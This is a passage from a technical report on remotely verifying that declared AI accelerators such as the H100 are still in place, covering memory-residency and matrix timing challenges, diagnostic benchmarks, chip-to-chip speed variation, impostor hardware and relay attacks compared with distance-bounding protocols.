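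Whether timing reveals a second machine depends on how finely the verifier can measure. Cankaya calls a group of locations that the probe cannot tell apart a "response-time domain". A server reads its own memory in 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching the same data from another server over a fast data-centre network takes one to two microseconds. If the probe is attached directly to the server's network cable and the connection is carefully tuned, the random variation is in the tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds, so the difference should be about ten times larger than the variation. Cankaya says that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet distinguished one server's memory from another's in this way, and that a probe for every server would be expensive.

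Earlier work ran into the same limit. Memory-printing fills a phone's free memory with pseudo-random data, so any malware has to move to the slower flash storage, and the resulting delay exposes it. Its designers preferred to put the timer on the phone's SIM card because network delays varied too much.

A verifier in another country cannot measure delays of a few microseconds, because internet delays vary by far more than that from one message to the next. But if the challenge makes the machine read a very large amount of memory, the small delay on each read adds up to a total the verifier can measure.

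### The residency test on an H100

Monfared and colleagues, whose matrix puzzle appeared earlier, also built a test of this kind. It checks whether a large block of data is resident, meaning that it is still in the GPU's own memory and has not moved to the host computer's. They loaded 60 gigabytes of challenge data into an H100, three-quarters of its memory. A test then proceeds as follows:

1. After a random wait, the verifier sends a batch of nonces.
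2. The GPU runs through the challenge data and scrambles them with a hash function, BLAKE2b, using a key that depends on the nonce.
3. It computes many instances of Argon2id in parallel, each with one mebibyte of working memory. They run in keyed mode, which mixes the challenge data into the hashing so that the GPU can't prepare the answers.
4. It combines the results into one digest and returns it.
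5. The verifier checks the digest and the time.

The method assumes that the challenge data are incompressible, as random bytes sent by the verifier would be.

In 550 measurements, Monfared and colleagues compared timings with the data in the H100's own memory and timings with the data in the host's memory, which the GPU read over PCIe. The two differed by more than 350 milliseconds. That is longer than a typical internet round trip between continents, so a distant verifier should be able to detect the difference.

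The 350-millisecond gap is shorter than expected, since moving all 60 gigabytes over PCIe takes nearly a second. Either the real gap was well above 350 milliseconds, or the test read only part of the data from the host. The size of the gap also determines how much data an operator could move without being detected. If he moved 5% of the data, the delay would presumably shrink in proportion, to around 18 milliseconds, and normal variation in network delay could hide it.

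They also tried warming up the buffer just before the challenge, which shortened the response, and running the test remotely. In both cases they could still distinguish data in the GPU's memory from data in the host's memory. They recorded the GPU's own timing as well as the total time, but a verifier who distrusts the operator can use only the total.

When language models ran on the same H100, their effect on the challenge depended on their size. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, needed more memory than was available, so part of the challenge data spilled into host memory and the response became visibly slower. Even at four bits per weight, the model would take up 36 gigabytes, which does not fit beside 60 gigabytes of challenge data. Monfared and colleagues were looking for such a slowdown, as with the matrix puzzle, but it would be a false alarm for a verifier who only wants to know whether an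 accelerator exists.

Monfared and colleagues spread the wait times between tests evenly from zero to two minutes, so that an operator would have to keep the data in place. They considered other distributions but saw no practical advantage in them. With evenly spread waits, a test is least likely to be imminent just after the previous one. An operator who cleared the memory for the first six seconds after each test would run a 5% risk of getting caught each time, compared with about 10% if the waits were exponentially distributed with the same one-minute average. But moving 60 gigabytes out and back takes about two seconds, so the operator would gain little.

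Monfared and colleagues measured the overhead by running language models for ten minutes under each of their four tests. The residency test had a negligible effect on power use and on the speed of text generation. The other three ran continuously and drew noticeably more power. These measurements understate the burden of the residency test, which comes mainly from the 60 gigabytes that the operator can't use. A small model that fits in the remaining 20 gigabytes runs at full speed, but they say that keeping the challenge data in place beside a very large model would slow the model significantly. A verifier could limit this burden by loading the data only for an occasional test, but would have to send the data again each time.

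Monfared and colleagues added a feature to stop operators from passing the work to a different model of GPU. Chips of different designs round floating-point numbers slightly differently, so a fixed calculation leaves a pattern of small errors that is the same on every H100 but not on other models. The test hashes this pattern and uses the result as a key for scrambling the challenge data. They do not claim that this is secure. If the calculation and its input never change, the key stays the same, and an impostor who obtained it once from any H100 could use it on other hardware.

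The larger limitation is that the slow case used the same H100, which did the hashing while fetching its data over PCIe. The result shows that a genuine accelerator cannot move the data out of its memory undetected, but it does not show how long a different machine would take. A different machine could hash a copy of the data in its own memory, avoiding the PCIe delay. A second H100 with the same 60 gigabytes would need about the same time as the first, plus the time for the nonces and the digest to travel. Monfared and colleagues acknowledge this case and consider it acceptable for their purposes, but a smuggler who left a decoy at the declared site could exploit it.

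## Diagnostic and burn-in benchmarks used as challenges

Data-centre operators already run programs that multiply large matrices, fill an accelerator's memory and time its connections to find broken hardware before it ruins a job. Chip makers and operators keep these programs working on each new accelerator model. A verifier could save a lot of engineering by turning one of these programs into a challenge, but the programs would need several changes.

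### What operators run

NVIDIA's own tests come with its Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), software for monitoring GPUs. NVIDIA's *DCGM Diagnostics* describes four levels of testing, each of which includes all the tests in the one below. NVIDIA measured the run times of these levels on servers with Hopper chips, the H100's generation.

| Level | Tests it adds | Time with 4 GPUs / 8 GPUs | Usual occasion |
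|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drivers, libraries and device access | Under 2.5 seconds | Before a server accepts a job |
| 2 | Memory contents, memory bandwidth, PCIe and NVLink connections | Under 2.5 / 10.5 minutes | After a job fails |
| 3 | Matrix multiplication, sustained speed, sustained power, data exchange between GPUs | Under 10 / 35 minutes | Before a server returns to service |
| 4 | Long memory test, rapid swings in power | Under 45 minutes / 2.25 hours | When an administrator is tracing a fault |

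The basic memory test fills at least 75% of the GPU's memory with one repeated byte and reads it back to check for differences, repeating this five times. At level 3, one test multiplies matrices for several minutes in 64-, 32- and 16-bit precision, while checking that data written to memory comes back intact. Another holds the chip at a target speed for 30 seconds, and a third uses matrix multiplication to push it towards its power limit for two minutes. The interconnect tests copy data over the PCIe and NVLink connections, then run the operations that GPUs in one server use to combine their results during training. The tests report a pass or fail for each GPU, with warnings, to an administrator or to a scheduling program that keeps faulty servers away from new jobs.

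Linpack, the benchmark behind the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, solves a system of $N$ linear equations, $Ax = b$, in 64-bit arithmetic. This takes about $\tfrac{2}{3}N^3$ operations, nearly all of them in matrix multiplications. With $N = 96{,}000$, the matrix $A$ fills 74 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, and solving the system takes about nine seconds at the chip's peak 64-bit speed. Owners of large machines submit the measured speed to the ranking, and operators compare it with what the supplier promised.

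Many operators also have their own routines. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), every new or repaired server must pass an acceptance test of 2 to 2.5 hours. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes a cluster built by DeepSeek, with a weekly check of every byte of GPU memory followed by a matrix multiplication that fills the memory. The much lighter check in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) multiplies two arrays before each job starts. The open-source stress test gpu-burn fills 90% of the memory by default and checks its own arithmetic (*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, 2024).

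Burn-in tests check for errors more than for lost speed. In *Guard*, Liu, Patni and colleagues (2026) report finding Amazon servers that passed burn-in and communication tests but slowed down training. In some, a network adapter had failed, but the servers still passed because NVIDIA's communication library had silently rerouted the traffic through another adapter. The team added one- to two-hour tests of sustained speed.

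### Why a pass proves little to an outsider

A DCGM report from an operator would not prove that the operator has a GPU, because anyone who has seen one passing report could type another. The basic memory test writes the same bytes every time, so an impostor knows the contents in advance and needs almost no memory to reproduce them. The level 4 test uses random data, but the software generates the data itself and reports nothing that depends on it.

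The operator also controls the program that writes the report. NVIDIA's *Diagnostics* warns that the tests run inside the installed software, so a failure can come from the host computer instead of the GPU. The host could also cause a false pass. Values that the operator enters on the command line override NVIDIA's pass marks, and the GPU does not sign the results. An option meant for internal testing also runs the diagnostics on fake GPUs. These properties are acceptable in a tool for operators, who have no reason to fake results when checking their own GPUs.

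The pass marks are also low. NVIDIA's sample settings for the PCIe version of the H100 require a memory bandwidth of 1,230,000, presumably in megabytes a second, which is about 60% of the card's rated 2 terabytes a second. The sustained-speed test requires 14.6 trillion 32-bit operations a second from a card with a peak of about 51 trillion. On paper, an older A100 or an RTX 5090 gaming card would pass both tests. The default minimum for PCIe bandwidth is zero. Low marks suit an operator who already knows which model they bought and wants to catch broken cards without rejecting healthy ones.

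Some operators derive their pass marks from the machines themselves. Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SuperBench*, describe the system that Microsoft uses for its Azure cloud. It runs each benchmark on all the servers in a new cluster, discards results that differ too much from the rest, and keeps the median result as the standard. For a benchmark that measures speed, let $F_{\text{obs}}(x)$ be the share of a server's measurements at or below speed $x$, and $F_C(x)$ the same share for the standard. The system computes

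$$d = \int_0^\infty \frac{\max\big(0,\; F_{\text{obs}}(x) - F_C(x)\big)}{\max\big(F_{\text{obs}}(x),\, F_C(x)\big)}\,dx,$$

scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the server passes if $1-d$ is above a set threshold. The zero in the numerator means that only slowness counts against a server. This is sensible for finding defects, but a verifier would also want to know about a chip that answers too fast, because it may be a newer model answering for an older one. And if a whole cluster consisted of the same cheaper chip, each server would match the standard perfectly.

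### Turning a diagnostic into a challenge

Four changes would fix most of these problems:

- **Seeded inputs.** The test builds its matrices or memory contents from the verifier's nonce. For a memory test, the contents also have to be slow to regenerate, as in a proof of space.
- **Checkable outputs.** The test returns something that only the full computation could produce, such as the root hash of a matrix product, in place of the word "pass".
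- **Outside timing.** DCGM's stress tests run for a fixed time, and the software works out the speed. A challenge has to fix the amount of work instead, so that the verifier can time it on its own clock.
- **Signed results.** The GPU signs the nonce and the answer with a key that leads back to its device key, though this alone does not establish the binding claim.

Linpack needs the least change because its answer can already be checked. The solution $x$ is a list of $N$ numbers, about 770 kilobytes for $N = 96{,}000$, so the prover can send all of it. The verifier multiplies $A$ by $x$ and compares the result with $b$, which takes about 30,000 times fewer operations than solving $Ax = b$. The standard program builds its matrix from a fixed seed, so the verifier would replace that seed with a nonce.

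A prover could save time, though, by solving the equations roughly in 16- or 32-bit arithmetic and then correcting the solution until it is accurate to 64 bits. A related benchmark, HPL-MxP, measures this method, and the supercomputer Frontier runs it eight or nine times as fast as ordinary Linpack, although on matrices that suit the method. A time limit based on ordinary Linpack would therefore be far too long, and a verifier would have to base the limit on the fastest method that gives an accurate answer.

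A challenge could also be much shorter than a diagnostic. Operators run burn-in for hours because some faults appear only after a chip has been hot for a long time, but a verifier looking for a decoy does not need to find those faults. However, a chip's speed during a short test may depend on its starting temperature.

### How much chips of one model differ

Chips of the same model do not all run at the same speed, so a strict pass mark will fail some genuine ones. Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, timed the same matrix multiplication on more than 90% of the GPUs in five American computing centres. Excluding outliers, the range of times was 7% to 9% of the median in four centres and 5% in the fifth. The slowest outlier took 1.5 times as long as the median chip.

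Most of the difference came from power limits. Because of manufacturing variation, some chips need more power than others at a given clock speed, and each chip lowers its clock to stay within its power limit. Two V100s, NVIDIA data-centre chips from 2017, ran at about 1,330 and 1,440 megahertz at the same temperature and nearly the same power, which made an 8% difference in speed. Performance on PageRank, a program that spends most of its time waiting for memory, varied by only about 1%. A challenge that tests memory bandwidth could therefore probably have a much tighter time limit than one that tests the matrix units.

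Repeating the test on a single GPU typically changed the time by 0.1% to 0.4% in two of the NVIDIA clusters, but by 6% in a cluster of AMD chips. *PAL* (2024) also reports that slow GPUs stay slow from day to day. A verifier can therefore repeat a challenge to rule out a brief disturbance, but a genuine chip that is always too slow will fail every time.

Newer chips seem to vary more. Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, ran matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 of Meta's GPUs, from the V100 to the H200. The variation between GPUs ranged from 1.6% to 14%, depending on the hardware and the data centre. They also recorded the average clock speeds of 286,212 H100s under full load, which ranged from about 945 to 1,980 megahertz. Because the time for a matrix multiplication is almost inversely proportional to the clock speed, the slowest H100 would take about twice as long as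 the fastest.

Heat explains part of this. Liu and colleagues list four GPUs whose clocks fell from 1.93 gigahertz at 50 °C to 1.38 gigahertz at 77 °C. Chips also differ when they run language models. In *GEM* (2026), the fastest of 128 L40s (a smaller data-centre GPU) was 10.8% faster than the average. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), a study of the H100 and H200, found notable differences between individual GPUs but less than 5% variation within a single GPU.

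*ClusterBench* (2026) goes too far in claiming that nobody has yet studied this variation with benchmarks of single components, since Sinha's and Golden's teams both timed matrix multiplication on its own. But neither measured how much memory bandwidth varies among H100s, which a verifier would need to know before setting a limit for a memory test.

With this spread, a limit 10% above the median time would fail some honest chips, and a limit of twice the normal time would pass nearly all of them. The looser limit excludes impostors only if even the fastest impostor takes longer than that. Even operators with full access to their machines make mistakes when they look for smaller differences. Liu and colleagues' system wrongly flagged 124 of 1,000 healthy servers and missed 78 of 1,000 slow ones. Microsoft's system found defects in at least one component in 10.36% of Azure's servers. An export-control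 agency that treated every failed challenge as evidence of diversion would accuse many operators who had bad hardware, so a failure should lead to a repair and a retest, or to an inspection.

### Fake GPUs on rental marketplaces

Companies that rent out other people's GPUs have already encountered fake ones. One of them, io.net, rewards independent suppliers for connecting their machines. In April 2024, when suppliers expected it to hand out a new cryptocurrency, its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, said that attackers had tried to connect about 1.8 million fake GPUs to the network, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. He called it a Sybil attack, in which a few people pose as many participants.

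Protos' *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that people were selling virtual GPUs for this purpose, and that others used leaked user IDs to add fake machines to the network's public listing. This suggests io.net had relied heavily on what each machine reported about itself. Shadid said tests had verified 120,000 machines of a reported total of more than half a million, but Protos questioned the lower number too.

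The repair, a security update, also disconnected genuine suppliers who had not yet restarted and updated their software. Active GPU connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000, according to ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024), a Chinese-language report. Because the drop includes those suppliers, it doesn't show how many of the GPUs were fake. The figures also come from the company itself, which critics were then accusing of exaggerating its supply.

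io.net's documentation describes a check that resembles a performance challenge. Under the heading *Proof of Work*, it says that suppliers' machines regularly solve computing puzzles, which show that the hardware is real and as fast as the supplier claims. It compares them to the puzzles of Bitcoin and of Ethereum before 2022. A puzzle like Bitcoin's would be a poor test of a GPU, because specialised chips solve it far faster and, as with the matrix lottery, many weak machines can share the work. Ethereum's old puzzle needed several gigabytes of memory and ran about as fast as the memory allowed, so it would at least have tested bandwidth. But it could not have told an expensive data-centre GPU from a gaming card with equally fast memory.

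For its rented H200 machines, io.net offers customers NVIDIA's attestation instead. According to *Confidential Compute Attestation*, the check takes about 30 seconds and can run while the GPUs are busy with other work. Like any attestation, it does not test the GPUs' speed. A customer would notice a slow machine because their job would take too long, but an export-control agency would not, because it runs no jobs on the chips it checks.

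## How much faster a genuine chip is than the best impostor

An export-control agency that uses performance challenges has to choose a time limit in advance, and whether any limit works depends on two other times. One is the longest time a genuine accelerator normally takes to answer, and the other is the shortest time in which any plausible impostor could answer correctly. The timing margin is the gap between them:

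$$M = t_{\text{impostor}} - t_{\text{genuine}}.$$

If $M$ is positive, any limit in the gap will accept every genuine chip that runs normally and reject every impostor. If $M$ is negative, some impostor is faster than some genuine chips, so any limit will reject some honest operators, admit some impostors, or both. "Normally" needs a definition because rare delays can make the longest time arbitrarily long. A verifier might use the time within which 99.9% of genuine answers arrive.

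If a genuine chip is faster than an impostor, a longer challenge can widen the gap. An impostor that takes 10 milliseconds longer on each multiplication finishes a chain of a hundred one second behind the genuine chip, which stands out against ordinary network delay. But if the impostor is faster, lengthening the task can't put the genuine chip ahead, because both times grow in proportion.

### Rated speeds side by side

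Manufacturers' published speeds give a first estimate of the margin. Let $B$ be the memory bandwidth of the hardware that answers and $R$ its rate of matrix arithmetic. Reading 60 gigabytes and multiplying two matrices with $N = 32{,}768$ take at least

$$t_{\text{read}} = \frac{60\ \text{GB}}{B}, \qquad t_{\text{multiply}} = \frac{2N^3}{R}.$$

NVIDIA's product page lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes a second and its 16-bit matrix speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second. The second figure has an asterisk, and according to an NVIDIA datasheet (2024), the starred speeds assume sparsity, a feature that skips zeros, and are half as high without it. Random matrices have almost no zeros to skip, so the figure that applies to them is about 989 trillion.

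The gaming card in the comparison is the RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory, according to NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090*. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090* lists its memory bandwidth as 1,792 gigabytes a second and its launch price as $1,999. The card's 16-bit matrix speed is 209 trillion operations a second when it adds the products in 32 bits. The newer accelerator is the B200, from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. neilmovva, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, puts its matrix speed at 2,250 trillion operations a second, and its memory bandwidth is 8 terabytes a second.

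The server has two 64-core processors, each with 12 channels of DDR5-6400 memory. Each channel moves 8 bytes 6.4 billion times a second, so the 24 channels together deliver 1.23 terabytes a second. The desktop PC has two channels of slightly slower memory.

| Hardware that answers | Shortest time to read 60 GB | Shortest time to multiply at $N = 32{,}768$ |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine H100 (SXM version) | 18 ms | 71 ms |
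| Desktop PC with no graphics card | 670 ms | Over 10 s |
| Two-processor server, own memory | 49 ms | About 3 s |
| H100 reading the host's memory over PCIe | 940 ms | 71 ms |
| Two RTX 5090s sharing the task | 17 ms | 168 ms |
| Five RTX 5090s sharing the task | 7 ms | 67 ms |
| One B200 | 7.5 ms | 31 ms |

These times are calculated from upper limits on speed, not measured. Real programs fall short of the rated bandwidth, and hashing the results adds time. A careful verifier would assume that an impostor reaches its full rated speed but would allow for a genuine chip running slower than its rated speed, so that honest operators don't fail.

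The published figures for the H100 have changed over time and differ between versions. NVIDIA's first whitepaper on the chip gave a preliminary bandwidth of 3 terabytes a second, which would make the read take 20 milliseconds instead of 18. In NVIDIA's datasheet, the version that plugs into an ordinary PCIe slot has a bandwidth of 2 terabytes a second and a matrix speed of about 757 trillion operations a second, so it would need at least 30 milliseconds for the read and 93 for the matrix work. The time limit has to allow for the slowest version unless the verifier knows which version it is testing.

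### Where the margin is wide

A bare key in a small device is far too slow to pass, and adding a desktop PC hardly helps. Even the server is much slower than the genuine chip on the matrix challenge, although recent Intel server processors have matrix units that could in theory cut its time to a few tenths of a second. Ivanov and colleagues found that the faster of their host machines took about 44 times as long as an A100 to compute the same checksum. They wrote the host's code to check answers rather than to match the GPU's speed, so a determined impostor would probably do better.

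The server is much closer on the memory challenge, taking less than three times as long as the H100. Faster memory modules, at 8,800 million transfers a second, would cut its time to about 36 milliseconds. Adding one gaming card instead would let the server nearly match the H100, because the card could read 32 gigabytes from its own memory in 18 milliseconds while the processors read the other 28 gigabytes in 23 milliseconds.

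The gap on the memory challenge is largest when the data has to move over PCIe. The calculated gap is more than 900 milliseconds, though Monfared and colleagues measured a smaller one. Newer connections reduce the gap. NVIDIA's Grace Hopper connects a GPU of the H100's generation to a CPU over a link that NVIDIA rates at 900 gigabytes a second, seven times as fast as PCIe. That figure seems to count both directions, so moving 60 gigabytes one way would take about 130 milliseconds.

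### Several cards sharing one task

Two RTX 5090s match an H100 on the memory challenge and five match it on the matrix challenge, so a genuine H100 is no faster than these groups of gaming cards and may be slower. Five cards cost about $10,000 at launch prices. By neilmovva's estimate, a B200 costs $30,000 to $40,000, so a smuggler could afford to leave the cards in an accelerator's place if diverted accelerators sell for near that price. The five cards would draw about 2.9 kilowatts, compared with 700 watts for an H100, but a remote verifier can't measure their power use.

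Several cards can split the matrix challenge with little coordination. Each card expands the nonce into the same matrices, computes its own rows of the product and hashes them, so the cards only need to exchange hashes. The residency test of Monfared and colleagues also looks easy to divide, because it runs many separate hash computations.

A memory challenge could resist being split between two cards if every step depended on data from anywhere in the 60 gigabytes. Suppose thousands of chains run at once, and each uses its current value to pick the next block at random. Half of all reads would then need data from the other card, so each card would have to fetch 15 gigabytes over PCIe. That takes at least 230 milliseconds, about 13 times as long as the H100 takes for the whole task. Each chain's running value would have to be as large as the blocks it reads. Otherwise, the cards could send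 each other the small running values instead of the data.

This defence does not work against accelerators with fast links. Two H100s in one server can exchange data at 450 gigabytes a second each way, so they would be slowed by only about 33 milliseconds. It also fails against a single B200, which holds all the data itself.

### Capacity rather than model

A time limit can set only a minimum on the hardware's capacity, because a faster chip can wait before answering. A B200 would finish the multiplication in less than half the H100's time, but it could delay its answer to match the H100, so rejecting answers that arrive too quickly wouldn't exclude it.

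An older model is therefore easier to fake than a newer one. According to NVIDIA, the H100 does 16-bit matrix arithmetic 3.2 times as fast as the A100, so any H100 could answer a challenge meant for an A100. Older accelerators can also work together to pass as a newer one. Two 40-gigabyte A100s could read the 60 gigabytes in 19 milliseconds and finish the multiplication in 113 milliseconds.

A pass therefore shows that the hardware that responded has at least a certain matrix speed and memory bandwidth, whatever model it is. That may be enough for an agency that wants to know how much computing power is at a declared site. But a pass is weak evidence that a particular H100 is still there, because other accelerators and a few gaming cards would also have passed.

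### Slack that the verifier does not see

A time limit has to allow for slow genuine chips, which makes it easier for impostors to pass. At the slowest H100 clock that Golden and colleagues recorded at Meta, about 945 megahertz, the 71-millisecond multiplication would take about 138 milliseconds. If the verifier set the limit at 150 milliseconds, an impostor would need less than half the H100's rated speed. Three RTX 5090s would pass, taking 112 milliseconds. Two would take 168 milliseconds at their rated speed and fail, but there are several ways to exceed that speed.

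**Overclocking.** Rated speeds assume a particular clock, and many chips run faster. The H100's matrix rating corresponds to about 1,830 megahertz, but the fastest chips at Meta averaged 1,980. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Rtx 5090 Spec's FP16 Tensor TFLOPS is ambiguous*, pengxuan.peng asked whether it was normal for matrix multiplication on an RTX 5090 to run 10% faster than the specification. Someone preparing an impostor could also buy several cards, keep the best, cool them well and raise their power limits. Running 10% faster, the two cards would take about 153 milliseconds.

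**Better code and algorithms.** One application of Strassen's algorithm might save another 10%, bringing the two cards to about 137 milliseconds, well within the limit. If the verifier sets the limit by timing an ordinary program, that program's inefficiency can add far more slack than this, as Ivanov and colleagues' hand-tuned checksum showed. A verifier could publish its reference program, pay for faster ones, and shorten the limit whenever somebody finds one.

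An impostor could cheat by using lower precision. Matrix units multiply 16-bit numbers and add the products to a running total of either 16 or 32 bits, according to the forum thread *Rtx 5090 Peak BF16 Tensor TFLOPS*. The RTX 5090 runs at 419 trillion operations a second with 16-bit totals, twice its speed with 32-bit totals, so one card using 16-bit totals could do the work of two using 32-bit totals. Summing 32,768 products in 16 bits should cause large rounding errors, so a tight tolerance would probably catch the trick, and a challenge in exact integers would rule it out.

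NVIDIA chose to impose the half-speed restriction on its gaming cards. neilmovva says the company removes it entirely on workstation cards such as the RTX Pro 6000. A single workstation card would presumably match two RTX 5090s on the matrix challenge without losing accuracy.

Each of these gains is modest, but they multiply. At first it took five gaming cards to match the test, but after the verifier allows for slow chips, overclocking and Strassen's algorithm, two can pass it. The comparison with ordinary computers changes much less. The desktop PC would still be dozens of times too slow, and the server would come close only if its processors had matrix units.

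### Setting the limit as a statistical test

With a time limit of $T$, the verifier can wrongly reject a genuine chip that took longer than $T$ or wrongly accept an impostor that took less. Raising $T$ makes the first error rarer and the second more common.

The verifier can time many genuine chips to estimate how often it will wrongly reject one. It can't estimate how many impostors it will miss in the same way, because a smuggler can look at the time limit and then buy enough hardware to meet it. The verifier can only work out which hardware could pass and what it would cost.

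Allowing for random variation between runs adds little to the time limit. If the times follow a normal distribution, a limit 3.1 standard deviations above the average falsely rejects one run in 1,000, and one at 4.75 rejects about one in a million. Even the wider allowance would add only 4.3 milliseconds to the limit for SAGE's half-second checksum. However, Ivanov and colleagues estimated the variation from 100 runs, too few to show how often rare long delays occur. Differences between chips of the same model are a far larger problem, since they widened the H100's range to a factor of two.

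Monfared and colleagues use an average instead of a single time. The verifier runs many rounds, subtracts a fixed allowance for delay from each time, and accepts if

$$\bar{T} \le \frac{1}{\lambda_{\min}},$$

where $\bar{T}$ is the average time per round and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the lowest acceptable number of rounds per second. Averaging evens out random variation, but a chip that works at exactly the minimum rate will fail about half the time, so the minimum has to be set well below what a genuine chip achieves.

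Their procedure, as written, also counts only the rounds with a valid answer. That would be a serious weakness in a lottery such as their matrix puzzle. An impostor with a tenth of an H100's speed could send a wrong answer whenever it has not found a solution within the H100's average time. It would complete only about one round in ten, but its recorded average time would be about half the H100's, because only its quick, lucky solutions would count. Counting every wrong or missing answer as a failure removes this advantage.

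### Ten false alarms a day

Suppose an agency tests 10,000 chips once a day and its limit rejects a genuine chip 0.1% of the time. It will get

$$10{,}000 \times 0.001 = 10$$

false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If the failures strike at random, nearly a third of the honest chips will fail at least once in a year.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how many decoys there are. If ten of the 10,000 keys belong to decoys and all of them fail, the agency gets about 20 alarms a day, half of them real. If there is one decoy, only about one alarm in 11 is real. Sending an inspector after each alarm would be expensive, and operators would soon learn to dismiss them.

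The obvious remedy is to retest any chip that fails. If failures are independent, a genuine chip fails twice in a row once in a million tests, so the agency would expect a false alarm about every 100 days. The retest also helps an impostor, raising a 5% chance of passing to about 9.8%. But an impostor has to pass every day, so its chance of lasting a week is still less than one in ten million.

Repetition can also make a test reliable when a single attempt is not. Suppose a genuine chip meets the time limit 90% of the time and an impostor 30%. If the verifier sends 20 challenges and requires at least 13 passes, it rejects the genuine chip about 0.04% of the time and accepts the impostor about 0.13% of the time. The 20 multiplications would take an H100 less than two seconds.

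This arithmetic assumes that failures are independent. A chip that is slow because of how it was made will fail the retest too, and the same ten chips will fail every morning. In that case the agency would do better to have someone inspect each chip once and then record a longer time limit for it. The inspection is necessary because a smuggler could otherwise register a weak impostor as a slow chip.

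### Busy and hot chips

A chip that is serving customers answers more slowly than an idle one, as Monfared and colleagues saw on the H100. Other GPU checks have had the same problem. *ShadowScope* (2025), which compares signals from a running GPU with reference recordings, reports that program scheduling and competition for resources can shift or stretch the phases of a computation, which raises the false positive rate.

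For a challenge with a fixed amount of work, the verifier can send many challenges and keep only the fastest answer. Other jobs, congestion and heat can slow a genuine chip on some attempts, so extra attempts give an honest operator more chances to meet the time limit. An impostor whose hardware needs at least 300 milliseconds will never meet a 150-millisecond limit, however often it tries. This method does not work for a lottery, where the amount of work depends on chance, because an impostor with enough attempts will eventually be lucky.

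If a chip is free enough to answer in time at one moment in five, the chance that it misses all of 20 challenges sent at random times in a day is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%. Among 10,000 such chips, that would still produce more than 100 false alarms a day. With 50 challenges a day, the chance falls to about 1 in 70,000, or one false alarm a week among the 10,000 chips, and the multiplications take less than four seconds of computing a day.

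A large training run can occupy many accelerators for weeks, so their operators would have to pause the job for a test at a random time. The verifier should give little notice, because a smuggler could use the time to connect a borrowed accelerator.

The challenge could open with a minute or so of untimed multiplication to heat every chip. Chips should then start the timed part at more similar temperatures. Poor cooling would still slow some chips, and an impostor with better cooling than the data centre would run a few percent faster.

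## Passing the challenge to a distant accelerator

A smuggler who answers with the diverted accelerator itself does not have to make up for a lower speed, as one using gaming cards does. Suppose a decoy in Kuala Lumpur holds the key of an H100 that now works in Shenzhen. The verifier sends a nonce, which the decoy forwards to the H100. The H100 multiplies the matrices and returns the root hash, which the decoy signs and sends to the verifier. The answer is correct and the signature is valid, so the only sign of fraud is the extra travel time, about 25 milliseconds for a round trip over 2,500 kilometres of fibre each way. Adding 71 milliseconds of computing gives a total of 96, well inside the 150-millisecond limit, which was set to allow for slow H100s.

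### Distance bounding

Relaying is much older than AI chips. *A Framework for Analyzing RFID Distance Bounding Protocols* (Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, 2010) traces it to a puzzle that John Conway posed in 1976. A girl who cannot play chess plays two grandmasters by post and copies each one's moves to the other, so she either draws both games or wins one. In 1987 Yvo Desmedt and two colleagues showed that the same trick defeats ordinary identification protocols, because a cheat can pass messages between an honest device and a verifier without understanding them. The attack is called "mafia fraud" after Adi Shamir's boast that his own protocol would stay secure even if it were run a million times in a Mafia-owned store.

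Contactless bank cards made the fraud practical. An accomplice could scan the lockers at a swimming pool until a card responded, then relay its replies by mobile phone to a thief at a shop's payment terminal. The main standard for such cards lets a card request up to 4.949 seconds to reply, which is long enough for a signal in fibre to travel the distance to the Moon and back.

Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, a paper from a 1993 conference, designed the first protocol that limits how far away the answering device can be. It keeps the slow cryptography out of a fast phase, in which the verifier times many tiny exchanges. A later protocol by Gerhard Hancke and Markus Kuhn is easier to follow:

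1. The verifier and the device exchange nonces.
2. Each side combines the nonces with a secret they share to compute the same two strings of $n$ bits.
3. The verifier sends a random bit and starts a clock. If the bit is 0, the device replies with the next bit of one string, and if it is 1, with the next bit of the other.
4. After $n$ rounds, the verifier accepts if every reply was correct and fast enough.

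Looking up one bit takes almost no time, so nearly all the delay is travel. A cheat could question the device in advance, but the device reveals only one of the two bits at each position. The cheat therefore knows half the replies on average and guesses the others, which gives a 3/4 chance of success in each round and about a 0.3% chance of succeeding in all 20 rounds.

A performance challenge requires a lot of computation between question and answer, so the verifier can't tell how much of the total time the messages spent in transit.

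### An owner who cooperates

In a mafia fraud, the device is honest and its owner knows nothing about the relay. Avoine and colleagues contrast this with "terrorist fraud", in which the owner helps an accomplice who stands near the verifier. In their example, a man under house arrest leaves home with his electronic ankle bracelet while an accomplice stays beside the monitoring equipment and answers with the bracelet's help.

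The smuggler is a cooperating owner, a case that Brands and Chaum left open. *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge Protocols to Avoid Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (Bussard and Bagga, 2004) extends their protocol to cover it by building the replies from the owner's secret key, so that anyone who can give all the replies can also work out the key. This deters an owner who wants to keep his key to himself, but the smuggler's accomplice at the declared site already has the use of the key. The decoy lacks computing power, but any H100 can supply the same matrix product.

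A cooperating owner can also prepare in advance. In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, an owner with full control of his device can try different nonces until the two strings that supply its replies come out identical. He can then send each reply before the verifier's bit arrives and appear closer than he is. With 20 rounds, about one nonce in a million works, and an ordinary PC in 2010 could try about 8 million a second. Avoine and colleagues found that earlier studies had underestimated what a cheating owner could do because they assumed he could watch the device's algorithm but not interfere with it.

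An accelerator's operator has that kind of control over the computation, though not normally over the signing.

### The cuckoo attack

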